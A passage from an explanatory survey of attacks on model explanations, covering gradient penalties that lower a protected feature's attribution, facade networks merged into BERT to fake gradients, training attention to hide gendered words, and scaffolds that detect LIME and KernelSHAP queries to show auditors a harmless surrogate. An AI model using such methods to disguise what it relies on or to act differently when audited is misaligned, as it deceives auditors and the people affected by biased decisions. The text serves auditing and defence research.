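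The manipulated COMPAS networks have a fidelity of about 81%, so they hardly qualify if a manipulated model has to make nearly the same predictions as the original. In the usual scenario, a developer wants to keep a biased model and disguise it, but here the developer ends up with a noticeably different model.

### Hidden or dropped?

Dimanov and colleagues consider two explanations for the low attributions. The network may have stayed much the same except that its slopes became flatter, or it may have stopped using the protected feature, perhaps relying instead on other features that reveal it. For example, someone listed as a "husband" in the Adult dataset is almost certainly a man. They favour the first explanation. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI) (2026)* classes their work under the second, as a case where attribution shifts from the protected feature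 to proxy features.

Their main evidence is a comparison with networks that couldn't use the protected feature because it had the same value for everyone in the training data. With five hidden layers, the retrained networks were about as accurate as the originals and clearly more accurate than the constant-feature networks. Dimanov and colleagues infer that the retrained networks were still getting information from the protected feature.

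Results in an appendix to an earlier workshop version weaken this inference. Dimanov and colleagues report that among deeper networks, the originals and those with the constant feature were about equally accurate, and the retrained ones were more accurate than both. The originals also had full access to the protected feature, so access to it can't explain why the retrained networks did better. Dimanov and colleagues suggest that the penalty acts as a regulariser, improving accuracy on new data by discouraging overfitting. The extra 100 steps of training might also have helped.

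The appendix is also hard to reconcile with the average accuracy losses in the table above, unless the shallower networks lost considerably more than 3 points. The paper defines the figure only as the difference between the two models' accuracies, so the minus signs could even represent gains.

The partial dependence plots also don't settle whether the network hides its use of the protected feature or uses it less. For each value of the feature, a plot shows the network's average output when everyone in the dataset is given that value. A network that only flattened its slopes would have the same average outputs as before at gender = 0 and gender = 1, with a different curve between them. Dimanov and colleagues conclude from their plots that the response to the protected feature can change significantly, but they don't say how much of the gap between the average outputs at the two real values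 remained. A much smaller gap would suggest reduced use rather than hidden use.

A more direct test would be to switch each person's recorded gender and count how many predictions change. This takes only one extra query per person for a binary feature, but the paper reports no such count. Some of the edited records would be unrealistic (off-manifold), such as a female "husband", but the test would at least distinguish a model whose output jumps when gender changes from one that doesn't depend on gender.

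Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, built this test into the training. They replaced the gradient in the penalty with the difference between the network's outputs for the two values of sex:

|f(xᵢ with sex = 1) − f(xᵢ with sex = 0)|

A step between 0 and 1 can't satisfy this penalty, so the network has to stop responding to sex. A network with one hidden layer, retrained on Adult with this penalty and the same α of 3, no longer depended on sex. Its test accuracy was unchanged, and it agreed with the original network on over 98.5% of predictions.

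This result complicates the comparison with the constant feature, at least for gender on Adult. If a network can ignore gender without losing accuracy, a network trained with a constant gender column should not be much less accurate than one trained with the real column. Any large gap between them probably comes from how the networks were trained, not from the missing information.

Begley and colleagues removed sex completely and changed fewer than 2% of Adult predictions, so dropping sex can't by itself account for the 10% that changed under the gradient penalty. Some of the difference may come from the networks, which differed in size and other details.

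Dimanov and colleagues show that a simple penalty reliably lowers the attributions of a protected feature, but they do not show that the networks kept using the feature. The results for LIME and Shapley values suggest that many of the networks used it less.

### Unfair without using the feature

Even if the networks really stopped using gender, an auditor who took the low scores as proof of fairness could be badly wrong. Dimanov and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example of five people, one young and four mature. The model uses only one number, which is unrelated to age, so every attribution method would correctly give age a score of zero.

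| Person | Deserves the good outcome | Gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Young | Yes | No |
| Mature | Yes | Yes |
| Mature | Yes | Yes |
| Mature | No | No |
| Mature | No | No |

The model's only mistake is denying the good outcome to the one young person, who deserves it. Its accuracy is 0% for the young and 100% for the mature. Among people who deserve the good outcome, 0% of the young and 100% of the mature get it. Overall, 0% of the young and 50% of the mature get it, and adding more deserving mature people would raise the mature group's rate towards 100%.

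One young person is too few to show discrimination in practice, but the same thing happens in large groups when other features are correlated with the protected one. Suppose a bank approves exactly those applicants who have a full-time job, and 80% of men and 50% of women have one. The approval rates differ by 30 percentage points, although the bank never looks at gender.

Before Begley and colleagues retrained their Adult network, the rates at which it predicted a high income for men and women differed by 0.193. After retraining, it no longer used sex at all, but the rates still differed by 0.184. The network now relied more on marital status and relationship (the column that contains "husband" and "wife"). A developer who wants a low attribution for sex on this dataset can therefore remove sex from the calculation, rather than hide its use, and keep almost all of the disparity.

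Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, precisely define several senses in which a feature "doesn't matter". The weakest is that the slope for the feature is zero at one input. A stronger condition is that the output doesn't depend on the feature anywhere near that input, and stronger still is that it doesn't depend on the feature at any input. A step that is completely flat around g = 0 and g = 1 meets the first two conditions for every real applicant and fails only the third.

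All three conditions concern only the model. Demographic parity also depends on who the applicants are. It requires the prediction to be statistically independent of the protected feature, so both groups must get the good outcome at the same rate. A model that never uses gender can fail this requirement if it uses anything related to gender.

A network can also use sex to reduce a disparity between the sexes. Begley and colleagues trained another correction to their Adult network, this time to achieve demographic parity, and the corrected network used sex to offset the effect of marital status and other features. An auditor who checked only for reliance on sex would have objected to this network and approved the one with a gap of 0.184.

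Given how loosely the two are connected, it isn't surprising that lowering the attributions had no consistent effect on fairness. Dimanov and colleagues compared the networks before and after retraining on six measures:

- demographic parity
- equal opportunity (the same rate of good outcomes among those who deserve them)
- equal accuracy
- equal odds (the same true positive and true negative rates)
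- disparate impact (the ratio of the groups' rates of good outcomes)
- the Theil index, an inequality measure based on entropy

Averaged over all depths, the networks became less fair for some protected features, became fairer for others, and changed little for the rest. For any one feature, the measures mostly moved in the same direction. In the detailed examples with five hidden layers, the retrained networks were more often worse on demographic parity and equal opportunity in the workshop version of the paper, but tended to be better in the conference version. According to the workshop appendix, networks with at most five hidden layers became consistently less fair, which Dimanov and colleagues found surprising and left for later work.

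## Merging a language model with a second network that controls its gradients

Retraining a network to lower an attribution can change many of its predictions and may stop it from using the feature. A developer can avoid both problems by leaving the original model intact and adding a second network that supplies misleading gradients. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, did this with BERT, a language model from 2018 that developers fine-tune for tasks such as classifying text. In preliminary experiments, they had trained the model itself to produce misleading gradients, as Heo and Dimanov did, but this noticeably reduced accuracy on language tasks.

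### One term for the prediction, another for the gradient

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and computes everything else from these. An auditor who wants one score per token has to combine the gradients for all the numbers in its embedding. Wang and colleagues use a version of gradient times input:

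aᵢ = |∇ᵢL · xᵢ| / Σⱼ |∇ⱼL · xⱼ|

Here xᵢ is the embedding of token i, L is the loss for the class the model predicts, and ∇ᵢL is the gradient of L with respect to xᵢ. The scores add up to 1, so each one is a share of the total. Because the formula uses the loss, a developer can't change the scores by adding the same function to every logit.

The manipulated model adds the outputs of two networks:

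f_merged(x) = f_orig(x) + g(x)

f_orig is the original BERT classifier and g is a small network that Wang and colleagues call a facade. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so ∇f_merged = ∇f_orig + ∇g. A function can be small and still have a steep slope. The original can therefore dominate the output while the facade dominates the gradient.

Suppose a sentiment classifier reads "the film sparkles". The margin is the logit for "positive" minus the logit for "negative", and each word's contribution is the margin's gradient multiplied by the word's embedding. (With two classes, the loss gradient is the margin's gradient times a factor that is the same for every word, so using the margin gives the same shares.)

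| Network | Margin | "the" | "film" | "sparkles" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.00 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Facade | 0.02 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Merged | 4.02 | 18.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The merger leaves the probability of "positive" at 0.98, but the share of attribution given to "sparkles" falls from 75% to 7.5%, and the share given to "the" rises from 5% to about 90%.

With text, a function can easily be steep and yet stay close to zero. Every occurrence of "film" enters the network as the same list of numbers, and no text corresponds to a slightly different list, so real inputs are isolated points in the space of possible embeddings. In the terms of Anders and colleagues' theorem, the data manifold has dimension zero, so every direction leads off it and a developer could in principle choose every slope freely.

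### Training the facade and hiding it

Wang and colleagues train the facade separately, to minimise

−λ Σ_{j∈A} aⱼ − H(g)

A is the set of tokens that should look important, and aⱼ is the facade's own attribution for token j. H is the entropy of the facade's predicted probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. The first term moves the facade's attribution to the chosen tokens, and the second keeps it from favouring any class. λ is 1,000. On its own, the facade classifies about as well as guessing would. One version scored 48.5% on a two-class task and 32.9% on a three-class task.

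This objective rewards the share of the facade's attribution that falls on the chosen tokens, regardless of how large the gradients are. So it doesn't guarantee that the facade's gradients will be large enough to outweigh the original model's after the merger.

A developer who simply added two outputs would leave an obvious second network in the code. Wang and colleagues therefore combine the networks layer by layer. Each merged layer carries the original's numbers and the facade's numbers side by side, and its weight matrix has the form

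[ W_orig  0 ]
[ 0  W_g ]

The zeros keep the two sets of numbers from mixing until the final layer adds the outputs. BERT's attention heads (explained below) already work in parallel, so the merged model just has more of them. The original uses 768 numbers per token and the facade uses 256. The total of 1,024 matches the larger published version of BERT, so Wang and colleagues could run the merged model with that version's code. They suggest shuffling the rows and columns and adding a little noise to the zeros to make the blocks harder to find, but they did not study concealment in depth.

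### Results on four tasks

Wang and colleagues tested two facades. One draws attention to the first word of the text, and the other to stop words, which are common words such as "the" and "of". The tasks were:

- judging whether a film review is positive or negative
- natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither
- answering questions about a passage
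- deciding whether a short biography describes a surgeon or a physician

The last three columns show how often the top-ranked token was the first word or a stop word, before and after the merger. All figures are percentages, and accuracy for question answering is the share of answers that match exactly.

| Task | Target | Accuracy | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
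| Sentiment | First word | 92.7 → 92.8 | 8.3 → 99.5 | 7.9 → 98.3 | 2.2 → 2.8 |
| Sentiment | Stop words | 92.7 → 92.2 | 13.9 → 97.2 | 12.5 → 95.5 | 10.0 → 10.0 |
| Inference | First word | 90.7 → 90.5 | 0.6 → 98.3 | 1.1 → 97.1 | 0.3 → 2.5 |
| Inference | Stop words | 90.7 → 90.4 | 5.1 → 79.2 | 4.9 → 72.1 | 4.0 → 3.9 |
| Questions | First word | 77.0 → 77.0 | 0.5 → 49.0 | 0.4 → 62.7 | 5.6 → 5.6 |
| Questions | Stop words | 77.0 → 73.4 | 12.1 → 40.8 | 12.8 → 40.3 | 7.9 → 13.6 |
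| Biographies | First word | 95.8 → 95.5 | 5.8 → 97.4 | 6.4 → 87.9 | 1.0 → 2.9 |
| Biographies | Stop words | 95.8 → 95.5 | 2.9 → 87.9 | 1.9 → 78.9 | 2.9 → 6.7 |

The merged and original models gave the same prediction for 99% of the sentiment examples and 98% of the inference examples, a much closer match than Dimanov and colleagues achieved. On the 313 biographies, the merged model made one more error than the original.

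SmoothGrad offered almost no protection, although Heo and colleagues had found it hard to manipulate on ImageNet. The facade must therefore be steep in a consistent direction around each embedding, not only at the embedding itself.

Question answering was the hardest task to manipulate. When tested alone, the facade ranked the first word highest in 99.7% of cases. After the merger this fell to 49%, and the first word's average share of the attribution was only 11.4%. This is probably because the facade's gradients were too small compared with the original's, which the training objective does nothing to prevent. The stop-word version also lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, by far the largest loss in the table.

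The facade barely changed Integrated Gradients attributions, probably because they add up to a difference between two outputs and the facade hardly changes either one. To give the facade more influence, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the original model with a penalty on its gradients before merging. On the sentiment task, Integrated Gradients then ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of sentences, and accuracy was 92.4%. On the inference task, the same step raised this share only to 5.6%. It also makes the method less appealing, because the developer has to retrain the original model.

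The method also works on LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. For sentiment, the share of sentences whose first word ranked highest rose from 2% to 81% with the input gradient but fell slightly with Integrated Gradients.

### Do the predictions depend on the highlighted words?

A procedure called HotFlip gives some evidence that the new attributions are false. It replaces the token with the largest gradient and repeats until the prediction changes. One replacement was enough for 31.7% of the reviews with the original sentiment model, while a similar share (31.4%) needed two with the first-word facade. HotFlip typically replaced the first word first, which had no effect on the prediction, and then needed as many replacements as with the original model.

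Input reduction instead keeps deleting the token with the lowest attribution for as long as the prediction stays the same. The remaining tokens are supposed to be the ones the model needs. With the stop-word facade, stop words made up 61.5% of the remaining tokens in the sentiment task, up from 21.7%, and in 28.3% of the reviews only stop words remained. The merged model gives the same prediction for these leftovers, but they didn't necessarily determine its prediction for the full review, so an auditor might be misled into thinking that the model judges films by words like "the". On question answering, the share of stop words rose only from 24.2% to 28.1%.

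A stronger argument is that the merged model contains the entire original classifier, and the facade adds almost nothing to the output. The merged model therefore relies on whatever the original relied on, except in the 1% or 2% of cases where their predictions differ. Retraining doesn't ensure this, because it can change what a model relies on.

### Hiding gender in the biographies

Wang and colleagues used the biographies to test whether the method could hide a bias. They removed 90% of the female surgeons and 90% of the male physicians from the data, so that gender strongly predicted profession. They then merged the biography classifier with the stop-word facade they had trained on film reviews. If this works, a developer can train one facade and reuse it for many models.

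The next table shows the average attribution of a gender pronoun. The figures in brackets compare it with the average token.

| Method | Original model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.017 (15% above) | 0.006 (56% below) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.017 (17% above) | 0.007 (51% below) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.021 (43% above) | 0.023 (54% above) |

The facade lowered the scores for pronouns under the input gradient and SmoothGrad, but these methods had shown the bias only faintly before the merger. An auditor who saw pronouns scoring 15% above the average token might not have suspected a problem. Integrated Gradients had shown the bias most clearly before the merger, and it showed the bias slightly more strongly afterwards.

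The stop-word facade lowers the scores of pronouns, which is a little odd because the standard list of stop words that Wang and colleagues used normally includes "he" and "she". The facade may have concentrated its gradients on other words in the list.

### Attention weights that hide the words a model uses

The facade does not change the original model's attention weights, which many people also read as explanations. Attention is the step in which a network combines its tokens into a weighted average, with weights αᵢ that add up to 1. BERT does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. A high weight seems to mean that the network is using that token, and researchers had used attention weights to check classifiers of these same biographies for gender bias. Wang and colleagues' merged models keep the original's heads unchanged, so an auditor would find the same weights as before.

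Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to falsify these weights. They mark certain words as impermissible, such as "he", "she" and "Ms.", and add a penalty to the classification loss:

−λ log(1 − Σᵢ αᵢmᵢ)

where mᵢ is 1 for impermissible words and 0 for all others. If these words receive half of the attention, the penalty is 0.69λ. At 1% it is only 0.01λ. An auditor of a network with many heads might check them one by one, so Pruthi and colleagues also tried a version that penalises whichever head gives the impermissible words the most attention.

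They chose tasks in which a model needs the impermissible words to do well. One was choosing between surgeon and physician. Another was identifying the gender of a biography's subject, with the correct answers taken from the pronouns. A third was sentiment analysis of film reviews, each with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia added. The whole review was impermissible, so a model that ignored it could only guess.

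They compared a simple network that applies attention directly to word embeddings, an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, and BERT. In the table, "without the words" marks models that never had access to the impermissible words. BERT's attention figures are for the head that puts the most attention on those words. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Model | Accuracy without the words | Accuracy before → after | Attention before → after |
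|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Embeddings | 93.8 | 96.3 → 96.2 | 51.4 → 1.3 |
| Occupation | LSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 → 96.7 | 50.3 → under 0.01 |
| Occupation | BERT | 95.0 | 97.2 → 97.4 | 99.7 → under 0.001 |
| Gender | Embeddings | 66.8 | 100 → 99.2 | 99.2 → 0.8 |
| Gender | LSTM | 63.3 | 100 → 100 | 96.8 → under 0.000001 |
| Gender | BERT | 72.8 | 100 → 99.8 | 99.7 → under 0.0001 |
| Sentiment | Embeddings | 48.9 | 70.7 → 48.4 | 48.4 → 8.7 |
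| Sentiment | LSTM | 49.1 | 76.9 → 61.0 | 77.7 → 0.07 |
| Sentiment | BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 → 90.2 | 96.2 → under 0.001 |

The gender task gives the best evidence that the models still used the hidden words. Without pronouns, no model exceeded 72.8% accuracy, yet the manipulated models stayed above 99% with almost no attention on pronouns. For occupation, the gap is only 2 or 3 points, so accuracy is weaker evidence of what those models relied on. The manipulation failed on sentiment for the two simpler networks, which lost much of their accuracy. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that these networks had too few parameters to meet both goals.

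Pruthi and colleagues also investigated how the models got around the penalty. An LSTM passes information from each word to its neighbours before the attention step, so the network can attend to the word next to "she" and still learn the gender. When the researchers set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero in the manipulated LSTM, it still got over 99% of the gender examples right.

The embedding network can't pass information between words, and the same test reduced its accuracy to about 50%. It had instead learned to give pronouns much larger embeddings. A weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 50 contributes as much to the average as a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 1.

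It is less clear how BERT managed this. Pruthi and colleagues blocked the exchange of information between impermissible words and all others, so neighbouring words could not carry the impermissible words' information. To make up for attention below 0.001%, the vectors would have had to grow about 100,000-fold, which seems implausible. The information may have passed through a route that the penalty did not cover.

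Attention can mislead in the same way in models that produce text. Pruthi and colleagues trained one model to reverse a sequence of symbols, a task in which each output symbol comes from a known input symbol. Attention on the correct input symbol fell from 94.1% to 0.01%, while accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.8%. The loss was larger in English-to-German translation, where attention on the matching words fell from 20.6% to 1.1% and the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, fell from 24.4 to 20.6.

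In a small study, three graduate students each looked at 50 biographies with the LSTM's most attended words highlighted. They thought that gender had influenced 66% of the original model's predictions and none of the manipulated model's. They rated the two models' explanations almost equally trustworthy, at 3.00 and 2.67 out of 4 respectively. The students agreed with one another almost perfectly.

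### Current language models

BERT and LSTMs are tiny by today's standards, and no test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to apply either manipulation to a current large language model. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, a doctoral thesis on attacks against attributions, Noppel (2026) calls the existing attacks on text initial and his own group's work on models of computer code preliminary.

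In principle, the two-term sum works for networks of any size. But a model that writes text chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and a facade would have to give nearly all of them equal logits each time. The results for question answering also suggest that a facade's gradients can be too weak to dominate on harder tasks.

One reason for the gap may be that gradient attributions are less common for large models. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that, on language, they have largely been limited to models like BERT. Integrated Gradients also needs a lot of memory, so *ICE* (2026), a method for evaluating explanations, leaves it out for models with 7 billion parameters or more. An auditor of a large model may therefore have to do without Integrated Gradients, the gradient method that best withstood the facade.

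Attributions for large language models can be misleading without any manipulation. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) hid a relevant passage in a long stretch of irrelevant text and tested seven attribution methods. All of them gave noticeable importance to the irrelevant text, and the error grew as the input got longer.

A heatmap that always highlights the first word doesn't prove that someone has added a facade. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so no position or token carried information about the label. The attributions still favoured particular positions and tokens. On sequences of full stops and commas, ModernBERT's input gradients strongly favoured the start. However, these models had nothing to learn, and the preference may be weaker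 in a model trained on a real task. In Wang and colleagues' unmanipulated sentiment classifier, the first word ranked highest in only 8.3% of reviews, so a figure of 99.5% would still be a good reason to investigate.

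## Classifiers that recognise LIME and KernelSHAP queries

Changing a model's slopes has little effect on LIME and KernelSHAP, but a developer who can recognise their off-manifold queries can answer them with a different model. Slack and colleagues built classifiers that do this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) compares the trick to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

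### Three parts

A scaffolded classifier consists of:

- a biased model f, which makes the decisions about real people
- a query detector, which labels each input as real or artificial
- an innocuous surrogate ψ, a harmless model that answers whatever the detector labels as artificial

The output is therefore

e(x) = f(x) if the detector labels x as real, and ψ(x) otherwise.

Real applicants get the biased model's decisions, while the explainer mostly receives the surrogate's outputs. The resulting attribution can accurately describe the surrogate, and the developer controls what the auditor sees by choosing that surrogate.

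He has to train only the detector:

1. He takes real records and alters them in the same way as the explainer would. For LIME, he adds random noise. For KernelSHAP, he replaces a random subset of each record's values with values from background records.
2. He labels the originals as real and the altered copies as artificial. A copy that happens to match a real record counts as real.
3. He trains an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart. Slack and colleagues used a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote.

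The biased model can be of any type, and the developer doesn't need its gradients or weights. The model stays intact, as BERT did when Wang and colleagues added a facade to it, and it decides every real case that the detector labels correctly.

LIME's queries are easy to recognise. The real COMPAS data have a long tail because a few defendants have very long criminal records or jail stays. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (Saito, Capel and colleagues, 2020) shows that LIME's copies instead form a compact, roughly round cloud. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) rebuilt the scaffolds with a different kind of detector and added noise to only three COMPAS columns (age, prior convictions and length of stay). The detector still classified 99% of its training rows correctly.

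KernelSHAP's queries are harder to recognise because they keep some of the person's own values, and often only the combination of values is unusual. In the same experiments, the detector for KernelSHAP classified 92% to 93% of its COMPAS training rows correctly.

If the detector labels a query as real, the biased model answers it and exposes some of its bias to the explainer, whereas a real person's record labelled as artificial is decided by the surrogate. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, describe the developer's task as a trade-off between agreement with the biased model on real records and agreement with the surrogate's explanations. A developer can send inputs to the surrogate only when the detector assigns a very high probability that they are artificial. This preserves agreement with the biased model on real records but lets more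 queries through to that model.

### Why KernelSHAP is harder to mislead

Let r be 1 for members of a minority and 0 for everyone else, and let u be an irrelevant feature that is also 0 or 1. The biased model returns r and the surrogate returns u.

Suppose the detector catches a share c of LIME's queries, regardless of their values of r and u. The average output is then (1 − c) × r + c × u, so LIME's linear fit gives race a coefficient of about 1 − c and the irrelevant feature a coefficient of about c. At c = 0.95, these coefficients are about 0.05 and 0.95. The biased model's decision about the actual person hardly affects them, because that person is one data point among thousands. LIME sends 5,000 queries per explanation by default, according to *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026).

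KernelSHAP's scores can't leave out the real decision in this way, because they must add up to the output for the person minus the average output for the background data, a property called local accuracy. The detector is meant to label the person as real, so the output for the person comes from the biased model.

Take a single background record with r = 0 and u = 0, and a person with r = 1 and u = 1. KernelSHAP needs four outputs:

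| Features kept from the person | Query (r, u) | Model that answers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | Either | 0 |
| Race | (1, 0) | Surrogate | 0 |
| Irrelevant feature | (0, 1) | Surrogate | 1 |
| Both | (1, 1) | Biased model | 1 |

Averaging over the two orders gives

φ_r = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

φ_u = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1

The scores add up to 1, as they must, and the irrelevant feature, u, gets all the credit. Without the scaffold, the query (1, 0) would return 1 and (0, 1) would return 0, so race would get 1 and u would get 0. The deception works here because the surrogate and the biased model give this person the same output, so the surrogate's feature can account for the total.

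Now take a person with r = 1 and u = 0. Her value of u is the same as the background's, so replacing it changes nothing. The only two distinct queries are (0, 0), which returns 0, and (1, 0), which is her own record and returns 1. This gives

φ_r = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1

φ_u = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

The explanation attributes the decision entirely to race. The detector can't prevent this by labelling (1, 0) as artificial, because her case would then go to the surrogate and she would no longer get the biased decision.

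With more columns, the developer can make race stand out less. Suppose this person's age also differs from the background, and the detector catches both the query that keeps only her race and the one that keeps only her age. The surrogate returns 0 for both, because u is 0 in each. The output becomes 1 only when race and age are both hers, so whichever is added second gets the credit, and each scores one half. With k such columns, each would score 1/k. Race's score still isn't zero, but it equals the others, so chance errors in the estimate can decide which column ranks first.

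The weights in KernelSHAP's regression add to the developer's difficulties. With M features, a query that keeps s of the person's values has the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. With ten features, a query that keeps nine of the person's values has a weight of 0.1, while one that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. The first therefore counts 70 times as much, although it differs from a real record in only one value and is probably among the hardest to recognise.

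### Results on three datasets

Slack and colleagues tested scaffolds on three datasets. Each biased model used one protected feature and nothing else.

| Dataset | Records | Biased model uses | Surrogate uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 defendants | Race | One or two random columns |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 US communities | White share of the population | One or two random columns |
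| German Credit | 1,000 loan applicants | Gender | Loan payments as a percentage of income |

The researchers added the random columns themselves, so the columns had no connection with race or the outcome. When there were two random columns, the surrogate returned 1 if exactly one of them was 1. In German Credit, the researchers used an existing column that was uncorrelated with gender.

LIME and KernelSHAP both identified the protected feature correctly when they explained the biased models without a scaffold.

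The next table shows how often the scaffolds succeeded. A scaffold succeeded against LIME if the irrelevant feature ranked first, and against KernelSHAP if the protected feature did not rank first.

| Dataset | LIME, one irrelevant feature | KernelSHAP, one irrelevant feature | KernelSHAP, two irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% |
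| German Credit | 91% | 85% | Not tested |

LIME failed almost completely. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) reports that the scaffold again succeeded against LIME every time on COMPAS, even with a second irrelevant feature.

With KernelSHAP, a second irrelevant feature made the deception less reliable. The Shapley example suggests why. If the background is all zeros and a person has a value of 1 for race and both irrelevant features, the biased model returns 1 for her, but the surrogate would return 0 because both of its features are 1. If the detector catches every mixed query, race and the two irrelevant features each have a Shapley value of one third. Race therefore ties for the largest value, whereas with a single irrelevant feature its value would have been zero.

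A scaffold with an 84% success rate would risk detection in a real audit because, as Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja say, a few correct explanations would be enough to raise the alarm. If an auditor explained ten randomly chosen COMPAS defendants with KernelSHAP, there would be about an 83% chance that race ranked first for at least one of them. With two irrelevant features, the chance would be 98%. An auditor using LIME on COMPAS would get no such warning.

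### Independent runs

Other groups have repeated these experiments, usually as a baseline for a new explanation method. Saito and colleagues ran LIME against scaffolds on all three datasets, and the protected feature never ranked first. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* gives the following results for COMPAS, based on 618 defendants who were not in the detector's training data:

| Explainer | Irrelevant features | Race ranked first | Race ranked second |
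|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | One | 0% | 98.4% |
| LIME | Two | 0% | 0% |
| KernelSHAP | One | 19.9% | 47.6% |
| KernelSHAP | Two | 41.6% | 23.8% |

Again, LIME was easier to mislead, and KernelSHAP did better with a second irrelevant feature. But the 41.6% figure may be unusually high. In repeats of the experiment with ten random seeds, race ranked first for 24% of defendants on average, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points.

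A feature that loses first place can still appear in the explanation. With one irrelevant feature, LIME ranked race second for nearly every defendant in the COMPAS experiment above, and it ranked gender second for all 100 test applicants in German Credit. An auditor looking for any sign of discrimination might investigate a protected feature in second place. But a high rank doesn't imply a large score. If the detector misses 5% of LIME's queries, race can come second with a score 1/19 the size of the irrelevant feature's, because the other columns score almost nothing.

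Saito and colleagues also found that LIME ranked the protected feature among the top three of nine for 43% of COMPAS defendants and 47% of German Credit applicants. The figure would be 25% if the irrelevant feature always came first and the rest were in random order, so LIME's rankings still showed some trace of the bias. On Communities and Crime, which has 100 features, the protected feature, the white share of the population, was in the top ten for only 9% of places, about the rate expected by chance.

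### The cost in fidelity

The scaffolds for LIME did not change the biased model's predictions on real records. Slack and colleagues repeated this finding for COMPAS in 2021. The scaffolds for KernelSHAP agreed with the biased model on only 91% of real records in COMPAS, 75% in Communities and Crime, and 80% in German Credit.

Every disagreement means that the detector misclassified a real record as a query and passed it to the surrogate. There must be more of these errors than disagreements, because the surrogate's output sometimes matches the biased model's. If the surrogate follows a random column with equal numbers of zeros and ones, the two outputs match about half the time. On that assumption, the COMPAS detector sent about 18% of real defendants' records to the surrogate, and the Communities and Crime detector sent about half of the real communities' records.

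This weakens the perfect score against KernelSHAP on Communities and Crime. For a community that the surrogate handles, the irrelevant feature does determine the output, so an attribution that ranks it first is correct. If the fidelity figure describes the same scaffold and similar records, only about half of the 100% were false attributions. A classifier that gives a different answer in a quarter of cases is also hardly the same biased model with its bias hidden. The COMPAS result is weakened less, because even if all of the 18% were among the successes, KernelSHAP would still have been wrong about at least 66% of defendants.

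A LIME scaffold can also lose fidelity if its detector is poor. In *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, the LIME detector for COMPAS scored 99% in training but about 85% on the test defendants, so the surrogate made the decision for roughly 15% of them. That experiment used boosted trees, which are built in sequence to correct earlier errors, instead of a random forest. The difference suggests that the near-perfect fidelity in the original work depends on how well the developer trains the detector.

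Even so, the KernelSHAP scaffold for COMPAS preserved more predictions than the gradient penalty of Dimanov and colleagues, which left about 81% unchanged.

### How accurate the detector must be

Slack and colleagues also tested detectors of varying quality, which they measured by F1 score. This score combines precision (the share of flagged inputs that are queries) with recall (the share of queries that the detector flags), and is 1 for a perfect detector.

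In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) replicated this part of the work on COMPAS and describe their results as nearly identical to the originals. LIME kept ranking race first until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, after which the deception quickly became effective. KernelSHAP began to fail at about 0.5, but its failures increased gradually, and misleading it completely required a very accurate detector.

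Which method is safer depends on how good the detector is. A poor detector sometimes misleads KernelSHAP but hardly ever misleads LIME. A good one misleads LIME almost always and KernelSHAP most of the time. A determined developer will aim for a good detector, so the results at high F1 scores are more relevant to an audit.

The simple calculation above predicts the sudden change for LIME. The irrelevant feature's coefficient becomes larger than race's once the detector catches more than half of the queries. This happens at roughly the same point for everyone, so nearly all the rankings switch together. A detector that catches exactly half of the queries and raises no false alarms has an F1 score of 0.67. The observed threshold is slightly higher, perhaps because LIME gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, which are the hardest to recognise.

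For KernelSHAP, the outcome varies more from person to person. It depends on which of a person's values differ from the background and on whether the detector catches the few queries with large weights. As the detector improves, the attack therefore succeeds for gradually more people. Poor detectors also send more real people to the surrogate, and race can drop from first place in those people's explanations without any deception. This may be why KernelSHAP appears to fail even when the detector is still poor.

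Chauhan and colleagues mostly used the original published code, so their replication confirms that the code produces the reported pattern but would repeat any mistake in the original design. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* gives more independent results because it uses a different type of detector, although its code was also adapted from the original.

The developer can adjust a finished detector by changing the confidence threshold for labelling an input as real. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja varied this threshold on COMPAS, using explainers with more realistic queries. Lower thresholds sent more inputs to the biased model, and the explainers more often ranked race as the most important feature.

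### Changing the explainer

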